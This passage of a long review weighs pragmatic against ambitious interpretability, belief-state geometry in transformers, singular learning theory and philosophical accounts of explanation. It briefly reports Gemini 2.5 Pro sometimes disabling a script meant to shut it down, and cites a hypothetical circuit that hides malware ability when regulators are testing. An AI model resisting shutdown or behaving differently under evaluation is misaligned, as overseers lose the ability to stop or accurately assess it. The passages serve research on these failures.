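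Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. He thought much of the AI safety field had stopped trying to make fundamental progress. He wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Christiano had at least known what such progress would feel like, but that younger researchers might give up on it without ever learning. Another commenter replied that many people don't believe safety requires a deep theory of intelligence, and that most progress comes from small improvements. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had long been sceptical of interpretability, called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

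Nanda's team may have kept more of the scientific ideal than Ngo's criticism implies. Its researchers accept correct predictions as evidence of understanding, such as a prediction that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. They tested a prediction of this kind when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They guessed from its written reasoning that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. When they told it clearly that shutting down came first, it always complied. The prediction succeeded, but it covered one behaviour in one model and required no knowledge of the model's internals.

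### Researchers who still want the whole mechanism

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered the DeepMind announcement within weeks. Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that future AIs will probably differ a lot from current ones, and that an alignment method is more likely to keep working if its developers know why it works. They are also more likely to notice in time if it stops working. Theory-first researchers make nearly the same argument, but Gao expects to get this knowledge by studying networks.

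Gao's evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how the small language model GPT-2 predicts which of two names comes next, such as "Mary" after "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. By training networks with very few connections, Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao says the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team built new networks to be easy to understand. Gao hopes researchers could learn how to build an understandable GPT-2 from a fully understood version of GPT-1.

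Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise. Gao considers this useful because researchers can measure their progress by passing harder tests.

Others are continuing interpretability research too. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* still describes the field as a new science that will let engineers trace a model's problems to their causes and fix them precisely. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study individual neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and test whether those neurons are useful for safety work.

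One commenter asked Gao what full understanding would consist of. A person can't hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model that might change the answer. Someone could settle for a well-supported estimate, but even that is difficult in networks that compensate for damage, and the commenter no longer saw how the goal would then differ from the pragmatic one.

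## Mathematical theories that predict what networks learn

Some researchers work on the kind of theory that a commenter asked about in the 2023 dispute, and a few use it to decide what to look for inside a network. They derive mathematically what training on certain data should produce, then train a network and check. Their position lies between the two camps because they start with theory but test it by inspecting the network.

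Two of these theories have attracted alignment and interpretability researchers. Computational mechanics, which grew out of research on how predictable chaotic systems are, is about what a good predictor has to represent. Singular learning theory is about which solutions a learner favours as it sees more data.

### What a predictor has to keep track of

Suppose a machine has three hidden states. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. Then it prints a letter. In state 1 it prints A 85% of the time, and B and C 7.5% of the time each. States 2 and 3 work the same way, with B and C as their most likely letters. An observer who sees only the letters can't know the state, but to predict the next letter well, they need to know how likely each state is. Those three probabilities are the observer's belief state.

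The observer updates the belief after every letter. Let η be the current belief, written as a row of three probabilities. For each letter *x*, let Tₓ be the table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a machine in state *i* moves to state *j* and prints *x*. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = ηTₓ / (the sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

| Letters seen so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
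|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |
| B, A | 59.3% | 35.5% | 5.2% |

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle nearer one corner, and the next letter does the same to the result. The beliefs after all possible sequences therefore form a fractal, a shape made of ever smaller copies of itself. Predicting this three-state machine perfectly requires infinitely many different beliefs.

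Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a transformer trained to predict the next letter should learn to represent these beliefs, arranged in this shape. This prediction is more specific than anything the natural latents theorem implies, because it describes the form of the information as well as its content.

### Looking for the fractal

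They trained a transformer on letters from this machine, which researchers call Mess3, without showing it the hidden states. The network had four layers and saw up to ten letters at a time. Its dimensions imply roughly 140,000 weights. For each letter, the layers read from and add to a list of 64 numbers called the residual stream.

The researchers recorded the residual stream, which is 64 numbers, for every possible input and calculated the correct belief for each. They used linear regression to find a matrix *W* and constants *c* that made *Wa* + *c* as close as possible to the correct belief, where *a* is the recorded residual stream. This fit can rotate, stretch and flatten a cloud of points, but it can't bend it. The flattened cloud closely resembled the predicted fractal.

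A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there. To check for this, Shai and his co-authors fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, and it still placed the other 80% well. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the same procedure put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, becoming clearer as the network's predictions improved.

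In Mess3, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief through a linear formula, so a network that represented only those probabilities would pass the same test. The fractal could therefore be just the network's output in another form. To address this, the researchers trained a network on another process, which repeatedly prints two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations followed distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31), so the network also represented differences between beliefs that affect only later bits.

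In that network, no single layer contained the full set of beliefs, so the researchers had to combine all the layers to read them. The theory is compatible with this but doesn't predict how a network will spread its beliefs across layers. It also doesn't guarantee a linear fit, since someone has built a transformer by hand that performs the task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues hadn't tested whether the networks used the beliefs they represented.

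### From beliefs to attention heads

An exact update has to go through the letters in order, because each belief depends on the one before. An attention head instead processes all the earlier letters at once and sums the results. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a transformer updates beliefs despite this difference.

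They noticed an unexpected second fractal partway through a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, and analysed the attention head to find its source. In this head, each letter acts as an independent push towards one corner of the triangle, and the push is weaker for letters further back in the sequence. If the machine moves to each of the other states with probability *x*, the theory predicts that the push shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3*x* per step. In one experiment *x* was 15%, so each letter's push should be 0.55 times as strong as the next letter's. The measured attention weights fell off at close to this rate and depended very little on which letters were in the sequence.

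In this version of Mess3, the machine prints its most likely letter 60% of the time. After A and then B, adding up the letters' separate effects gives beliefs of about 35%, 53% and 13%, while the exact answer is 32%, 51% and 17%. A later part of the network turns the approximate fractal into the correct one, a step that Piotrowski and colleagues can't yet describe mathematically.

The theory explained the second fractal only after someone had seen it, but the same formula has a consequence that is easy to test. If *x* is more than a third, 1 − 3*x* is negative, so the pushes should alternate between towards a corner and away from it. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head shouldn't be able to do this, but two together could. Transformers with one head did perform worse in these cases, and those with two learned the alternating pattern. Many interpretability researchers have reported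 that heads specialise, and this theory gives a reason why they must when *x* is more than a third but needn't otherwise.

### Towards real language models

Language depends on many hidden variables, such as the topic, the speaker and the tense. Five variables with three values each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a belief about all the combinations takes 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs about each variable take two dimensions each, or 10 in total. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Transformers learn factored representations* that transformers would tend to represent the variables separately. They tested this on data from five hidden processes whose outputs they had merged into single symbols. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations.

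When the researchers replaced some of the symbols at random, separate beliefs were no longer enough for the best predictions. The networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later. This is encouraging for interpretability because it gives a reason to expect a network to have parts that people can study one at a time. However, the networks were again small, and the researchers had built the parts into the data.

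Three papers from 2026 get closer to real language models. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while pushing its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens (words or parts of words), always to a neighbour on a ring. A network with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on the text, partly tracked which direction was active. A linear fit to its activations accounted for 49% of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs. But the figure was 41% for a network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, so most of the tracking didn't require learning the ring. The way the network arranged the eight directions is better evidence that it learned the ring. Of the 2,520 possible ways to order them around a ring, the true one fitted its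 activations best, while in the comparison networks it was about average.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from a hidden-state machine and repeated this for 40 machines, 30 of which they designed for the study. After reading enough letters, the models predicted well, and linear fits at the best layer recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers wrote a different belief into the last ten positions, the models' predictions changed to match that belief. Writing in a random belief didn't have this effect.

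This is probably the programme's most impressive result, because researchers used the theory to decide what to look for in ordinary models that nobody had trained for the purpose. One weakness is that Balcells and colleagues chose machines that the models could predict well. Beliefs were also surprisingly easy to read from activations on much simpler sequences, so some of the high scores come from structure that has little to do with the machine. Finally, a belief includes a prediction of the next letter, and that prediction alone may have caused the changes in output.

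In ordinary text, nobody chooses the hidden variables, so it is much harder to know what beliefs to expect. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that formed triangles or pyramids on web text. In 5 of the 13 best candidates, a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This happened in none of the three random groups. Only one of the five also stood out when Levinson tried to steer the model with it. It seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person, though one of its three corners was hard to interpret. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right. The theory predicted only the general kind of shape, not which variables would have one.

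### The room around a solution

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can work equally well. Suppose a small network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, and the correct output is always 0. Its loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, might be (*ab*)². This is 0 whenever either weight is 0, so if *b* is 0, *a* can be anything. A solution whose weights can vary like this without changing the loss is called degenerate.

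The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the amount of freedom. For a solution *w*\*, let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher than at *w*\*. As ε approaches zero,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1)

where *c* is a constant and *m*, the multiplicity, is a whole number that makes a smaller difference. With a single weight and a loss of *w*², the weights between −√ε and √ε qualify, so *V* = 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, *V* = 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. A model with *d* weights and no degeneracy has λ = *d*/2. In the example with *a* and *b*, λ is 1/2 and *m* is 2, so by this measure the two weights count as one. A low coefficient therefore indicates a simple solution, however many weights the network has.

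The coefficient matters because of what it implies for a Bayesian learner, which spreads its probability over all possible weights and shifts it towards those that fit the data. The free energy of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the learner's probability for that region, up to a constant that is the same for every region. The learner therefore favours the region with the lowest free energy. Watanabe showed that after *n* examples, under certain technical conditions, the free energy around *w*\* is

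*F* = *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a remainder that stays bounded

where *L* is the average loss at *w*\* on those examples. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. The third is a small correction for multiplicity, and the remainder includes how likely the learner thought the region was at the start.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. If we ignore the last two terms, the simple solution's free energy is lower by about 268 after 10,000 examples, so the learner puts almost all its probability on that solution. After 100,000 examples, the complicated solution has the lower free energy, by about 540. The free energies are equal at around 43,000 examples, and near that point the learner switches quite suddenly. Interpretability researchers see something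 similar when a circuit forms over a short stretch of training. But developers don't train networks by Bayesian inference, and how far the result applies to ordinary training is still open.

### A circuit forming during training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for these changes in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Nobody can calculate the coefficient of such a model exactly, so they estimated it by randomly varying the weights near their current values and measuring how much the loss rose. They repeated this throughout training and marked the points where the estimate levelled off, which divided training into five stages. Then they examined what the model had learned in each stage.

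| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads in the third stage record which token came before each position, and the induction heads in the fourth stage use this record to find the last time the current token appeared and copy what followed. The model's two layers contain only attention heads, which made this circuit easier to identify.

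The theory gave the researchers a reason to divide training where the curve was flat, and most of the stages turned out to be meaningful. It didn't predict which circuits would form, or when. They knew to look for induction heads because interpretability researchers had already described them. Despite the word "drives" in the title, Hoogland and colleagues showed only that the changes happened together, and they say they have not yet established a causal connection. The coefficient also fell during the third stage, while part of the circuit was forming. In the usual account of these transitions it rises, as in the example with two solutions, and the researchers say that explaining the fall is an open problem.

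If the method works on much larger models, it could show that something important had changed before researchers knew what to look for. They would still have to work out what had changed, and a small but dangerous mechanism might barely affect the coefficient of a whole model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduces refined versions of the coefficient for studying attention heads, which may help with smaller changes.

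### What theory and interpretability could give each other

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues, April 2026) makes a broader case for theory. It argues that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, which would derive facts about training and its results from first principles, as physicists do for moving bodies. The researchers want it to make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and to be explicit about where it stops working. They count singular learning theory as an attempt at the same goal with different tools.

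They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and think each needs the other. Theorists could test what interpretability researchers usually assume, for instance that features correspond to directions in a network's activity, or that only a few are active at once. They could also explain why circuits form at all. Interpretability researchers can give theorists well-described phenomena to explain. Theorists have already written several papers prompted by induction heads, and several prompted by the wave-like features in networks that learn modular addition. Theorists have often worked with very simplified data, so they benefit from seeing what networks do with more realistic structure.

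Belief states show how theory might correct the common assumption that a network with spare dimensions will give every feature a direction at right angles to the others. The three states of Mess3 form the corners of a triangle in a plane, so their directions can't all be at right angles, however many dimensions are free. Shai and colleagues argue that this overlap is useful because it places similar predictions close together. Removing it as interference would discard part of what the network had learned.

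Learning mechanics has also had a success with large models. Developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The best value normally changes as networks get wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings so that the best value stays nearly constant, which lets developers tune a small network and use the result on a large one. The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at realistic sizes. Theory-first researchers ask for predictions like this, about systems that nobody has trained yet. But this one only covers how to train a network well, not what the network will do.

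Another mismatch with what Yudkowsky and Soares want is that Simon and colleagues expect the theory to describe overall statistics and average cases, and prefer accurate estimates of these to worst-case guarantees. A theory could predict a model's average error to several decimal places and still miss the one situation in which the model deceives its operators. The Alignment Research Center also works with averages in its Matching Sampling Principle, but it wants estimates for a network with particular weights, including the probability of very rare failures.

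### Beliefs without goals

Researchers in both programmes have so far said little about a network's goals. Singular learning theory can measure how complex a solution is, but this measure doesn't distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one of the same complexity. Simon and his co-authors put a model's goals under a third heading, psychology, and place interpretability between psychology and learning mechanics.

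Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) have brought computational mechanics closest to the subject in *Beliefs in Feedback*, which studies agents that respond to one another. They trained small transformers on the combined record of what the agents did, and found a separate belief in the networks about each agent's hidden state. Replacing the belief about one agent closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those the new belief implied, although the method didn't work for every process they tried. In another experiment, two to five agents passed messages around a circle. For five agents, separate beliefs need at most 40 dimensions, while a joint belief needs up to 59,048. With three or more agents, the networks' activations matched the separate beliefs almost exactly.

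An agent in this work is a machine with a memory but no desires, which takes inputs and produces outputs at random according to fixed rules. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of output can be described as two such agents reacting to each other. The method is therefore very general, but finding such a description is no evidence that the process contains agents in the ordinary sense. Kosoy's problem with goals is similar, because even a stone's behaviour fits some goal perfectly.

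The observer's view of the agents also matters. When the researchers hid one agent's actions, the ideal observer's beliefs no longer separated neatly and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The transformers' representations also became more complicated. Text leaves out most of what its writers see and do, so a language model's beliefs about people may not separate neatly either.

Even a complete map of those beliefs would describe only what a model expects, not what its goals are. A model can represent that a character in a story is lying without having any reason to lie itself. The experiments here all use networks trained to predict. Developers also train current models with rewards for completing tasks, which seems a likelier source of goals. In 2024 Shai and colleagues suggested extending computational mechanics to agents trained by reward. To cover goals, such a theory would have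 to predict what the network represents about the outcomes it steers towards, as well as its beliefs about the world.

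## Whether description and theory are different kinds of understanding

Someone with a complete circuit diagram of a network but no theory of its goals would have a very good description of it. Whether they would also have an explanation depends on what counts as one, and philosophers of science disagree about that. At least three of their accounts are relevant here: explanation by law, by unification and by mechanism.

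### Laws, unification and mechanisms

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that people explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the circumstances. For example, a balloon swells in the sun because the sun heats the gas inside it, and gases at constant pressure expand as they get hotter. A law has to be more than a generalisation that happens to be true. If every member of a school board is bald, that doesn't explain why any one of them is bald.

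The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes much of the later debate as a reaction to this account. In one famous objection, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees. Someone who knows that light travels in straight lines can deduce either length from the other. But the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, so a correct deduction from laws isn't always an explanation.

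Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher thought that explanations unify many apparently separate facts by deriving them from a few patterns. Newton's cannonball falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so gravity there should be 3,600 (60²) times weaker, and the Moon should fall about 1.4 millimetres in a second, which it does. One law covers both, though people had long thought they obeyed different rules.

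The third account comes from biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end. For example, an electrical pulse reaches the end of a nerve cell and lets calcium in. The calcium makes small sacs release a chemical, which crosses a gap and opens channels in the next cell. This description explains how the signal gets across, even though it isn't a universal law, since some nerve cells connect in other ways.

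The chatbot's circuit is clearly a mechanistic explanation. The neurons are its entities, summing inputs and setting negative totals to zero are their activities, and the weights organise them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) contrasts such explanations with merely descriptive models, which don't try to capture causes. "C is active on French questions" is merely descriptive, whereas "C computes AND, so forcing B to 0 will turn C off" is a testable causal claim. The comparison with natural history therefore fits a list of features much better than it fits a tested circuit.

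But the circuit isn't a law, since nothing in it implies that another chatbot would contain an AND in the same place, or at all. It also unifies very little. A theory-first researcher who wants laws or unification can accept that the circuit is a mechanism and still be dissatisfied.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three questions about any system that processes information. His example was a cash register. It adds prices instead of multiplying them, partly because a free item should leave the bill unchanged.

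| Level | Question | Cash register | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it work out, and why that? | The sum of the prices, because this matches how shops charge | Which reply best serves its purpose, if it has one |
| Algorithmic | By what steps and representations? | Adding digits from the right and carrying | Representing "French" and "question", then combining them with AND |
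| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Gears or transistors | Weights, and the chips that multiply them |

A circuit provides an explanation at the algorithmic level and connects it to the weights, while an agency theorist mostly asks questions at the computational level. Suppose one company trains a chatbot to reply in the user's language, and another trains one to agree with French customers so that they buy more. The same three neurons could compute the same AND in both chatbots. The chatbots would presumably differ elsewhere, so more circuits might help tell them apart, but only if the researchers knew what sort of difference to look for.

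Williams and colleagues describe three hypothetical circuits that suppress information a model has. The first hides the model's ability to write malware when the model detects that regulators are testing it. The second withholds public figures' home addresses. The third withholds a possible diagnosis from users with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Standard interpretability methods might label all three "deceptive", but developers would want to remove only the first. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, and whether current models have intentions is controversial.

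Not all theories belong to Marr's computational level. Simon and colleagues compare their own mathematical theory of training to his implementation level, the furthest from a model's goals. Agent foundations and learning mechanics are both theories, but they approach interpretability from opposite ends of Marr's levels. Researchers can also use one level to guide work at another. In the work on belief states, they used an argument at the computational level to decide what to look for in a network's activity.

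### A chip that people already understood

Neuroscientists can't easily tell whether their methods reveal how the brain works, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on a system people do understand, the MOS 6502 processor, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 main transistors accurately enough to simulate it running real games. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons, and *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as behaviours.

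| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time and see whether the game starts | 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped only one | No transistor is specific to a game; they do simple jobs such as addition |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few tracked brightness closely | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting it |
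| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Several real connections | It also missed some, such as an effect of the accumulator on the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

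None of this revealed what electrical engineering students learn about a processor, which is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using units such as adders and registers, and then fetches the next one. From the 186 transistors, a neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that there was a *Donkey Kong* transistor, much as someone who tested the chatbot only on questions would wrongly call C a French neuron.

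The study gives some support to theory-first researchers. Like interpretability researchers, Jonas and Kording had complete data and could intervene on anything, but this wasn't enough to understand the chip. They write that better theories were the most obvious thing that could have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. They could also simulate the chip perfectly without understanding it, just as interpretability researchers can already run a network they don't yet understand.

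But the methods missed a mechanism. Adders and registers are parts that interact in an organised way, and the engineers' account of them contains no general law of computation. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against describing a system in the wrong units, which Bushnaq and Wentworth also complain about. Jonas and Kording also suggested experiments that isolate one computation and methods that look for hierarchical structure, neither of which requires a theory of processors first. Their own tests were also quite crude, because they couldn't choose the code the chip ran. An interpretability researcher can at least choose two prompts that differ in one respect.

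In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording mention one possible standard for understanding part of a system: describing it so accurately that an artificial component could replace it. Olah and colleagues roughly met this standard when they set the weights of curve detectors by hand. But even a perfect account of the microprocessor would leave out the rules of *Donkey Kong*, which are in the game's program and not in the chip. A trained network has no such division between program and chip. If it has goals, they presumably depend on the same weights as everything else, and a researcher who had described much of its machinery might still not know which parts amounted to a goal.

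### Kepler's planets and Carnot's engines

People who expect description to develop into theory can point to astronomy. Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations to find that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to go round it, and 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141. Kepler couldn't explain the pattern correctly, but Newton could use it to find the form of his law of gravity. For a circular orbit of radius *r* and period *T*, the acceleration towards the Sun is 4π²*r*/*T*². If *T*² is proportional to *r*³, the acceleration must be proportional to 1/*r*².

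The example supports cataloguing less than it seems to. Astronomers had recorded and predicted the planets' positions for well over a thousand years without finding Kepler's law. Kepler found it because he was convinced that the solar system had a simple mathematical order, and he tried several wrong ideas about that order first. Newton also needed a theory of motion that came largely from experiments on Earth. Kepler's laws described the planets very well but did not apply to cannonballs. Newton's theory covered both, and in 1846 astronomers used it to find Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

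In the history of heat, by contrast, a general theory came before the mechanism. In 1824 Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. Suppose a perfectly reversible engine gets 20 units of work from some heat, and another engine gets 30 from the same heat at the same temperatures. Someone could use 20 of the better engine's 30 units to run the reversible engine backwards, which would return the heat to the boiler and leave 10 units of work without burning any fuel. They could repeat this forever. Carnot concluded that this was impossible, so no engine can get more work from the heat than a reversible one working between the same temperatures. In modern terms, an engine running between 100°C and 20°C can turn at most about 21% of its heat into work.

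Carnot's argument for a limit on the efficiency of heat engines doesn't mention pistons or steam, and a catalogue of engine parts wouldn't have revealed the limit. Carnot even thought that heat was a fluid, and physicists explained it by the motion of molecules only decades later. His result is probably the best precedent for agent foundations, which seeks theorems about every agent of a given kind, whatever it is made of. But engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century before Carnot, and they could learn from boilers that exploded. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines as a case in which technology came before theory.

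Carnot's limit also makes it harder to argue that laws and mechanisms are the same sort of thing. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats a scientific law as a mechanism with exceptionally broad scope. If so, a circuit differs from a law only in degree, and researchers could get from circuits to laws by finding circuits that apply more widely. This may be true of some laws, but Carnot's limit is general because it doesn't depend on any particular mechanism, so studying one engine after another wouldn't obviously have led to it.

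### Proposed standards for interpretability

Several philosophers and interpretability researchers have tried to say what a good explanation of a network would be like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who wrote *Evaluating Explanations*, were partly responding to a case in which two teams had proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same task. They collect criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Three seem to them the most important for choosing between explanations:

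- **Simplicity**, for which they offer several measures, such as the length of the explanation in bits.
- **Fruitfulness**, which is how well the explanation predicts data that nobody had when they devised it.
- **Being hard to vary**, meaning that small changes to the explanation make it worse. If someone can always rescue an account by adding another feature to the dictionary, it is easy to vary.

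Fruitfulness is close to what theory-first researchers mean by principled understanding, at least if the new data come from new conditions. The paper also gives a measure of unification, which works roughly like this. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. One explanation is that the coin has a fixed bias, either 70% or 30% towards heads, with equal probability. Another is that it is fair. Both give each flip, taken alone, a 50% chance of heads. But the first gives ten heads a probability of about 1.4%, and the second about 0.1%. The first makes the ten heads about 14 times more probable entirely because it connects the flips to one another.

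*Evaluating Explanations* rates circuits well on accuracy and on making testable claims, but poorly on unification and on appeal to general laws. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, and they have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare counting a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved. They think interpretability researchers should look for laws, and they say that law-seeking sciences have tended to progress faster, though they offer little evidence for this. They consider laws compatible with mechanisms, because a mechanism can have high-level parts and a law can help explain how those parts behave.

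Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also doubt that anyone can describe a network without a theory. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already made assumptions about what features are like. If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, researchers can't put off theory until their observations are complete, and can only choose whether to state and test the theory they already assume.

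They also admit that interpretability rests on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour, and they give no argument for it. Yudkowsky expects a very capable AI to have alien concepts, so he would probably reject the conjecture. If he is right, the mechanism would still exist, but nobody could use it to explain anything to a person.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more concerned with how researchers get from an observation to a mechanism. They propose five principles, along with a warning that the choice of measurement affects all of them:

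1. Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Neuron A in the chatbot looked like a French detector, but it also stored DNA.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information it uses. Someone might be able to read a user's politeness from the chatbot's activity even if no reply depended on it.
3. Distinguish whether a part matters from what it does. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden silence had disrupted other regions.
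4. Find out how the parts depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides it didn't, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the unit.

Most of these steps make a description more reliable. The fifth could turn descriptions into something more general, because whatever stays the same while the details change is a candidate for a law. Hu and colleagues support their approach with the history of neuroscience, where researchers first studied single cells that respond to faces, then patterns across many cells, and then how those patterns change over time. The questions became more precise, but the field's standard methods also did badly on the microprocessor, so its history is only modest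 evidence that careful inference will lead to a theory.

### Which disagreements are about words

Some of the dispute goes away once people define their terms. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), many researchers now call any inspection of a model's internals "mechanistic", and current work rarely mentions causes. People can fairly say that interpretability often only describes if they mean this broad sense, and that it explains if they mean circuits that have passed intervention tests. A theory-first researcher who reserves the word "explanation" for laws could also agree with an interpretability researcher about every fact about the chatbot and disagree only about what to call their shared knowledge.

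Other disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the words "explanation" and "theory". One is whether general regularities determine which mechanisms and goals training produces. The belief-state results suggest that such regularities determine what a predictor represents, but there is no comparable result for goals.

Researchers also disagree about whether a network has a single correct division into parts. Interpretability researchers often write as if it does. Williams and colleagues doubt it. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without calling any one of them the true level, and they argue that the best division depends on what someone wants to predict or control. On this view, it needn't be a problem that a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several. Wentworth's work on natural latents is a bet on something closer to the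 opposite, and experiments are needed to find out whether real networks meet the theorem's conditions.

The last disagreement is whether researchers could find out what a system is trying to do by studying its mechanisms, without first defining what "trying" means. Research on beliefs suggests that definitions and experiments can improve together. Early studies trained classifiers to predict whether a statement was true from a model's internal activity, and one study described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide suitable behaviour. They also found that the classifiers often failed on new kinds of statement. Other researchers then built better datasets and intervened on the activity to check that it affected the model's answers.

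A philosophical definition led to a better experiment here without requiring a complete theory of agents. But believing that a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, and Williams and colleagues say that researchers have hardly investigated whether AI systems have mechanisms that distinguish beliefs from intentions.

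## How general a complete account of a small network is

Interpretability researchers have probably studied small networks trained to do modular addition more thoroughly than any others, so these networks offer the best test of how far an account of a mechanism extends. In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a limit called the modulus, as on a clock. For example, 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. The researchers chose the task, so they know what the network should compute. If descriptions of circuits can lead to laws about a class of networks, that should happen first with these networks.

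### Turning numbers into angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it adds two numbers *a* and *b*:

1. It places each number on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* gets the angle 360° × *ka*/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
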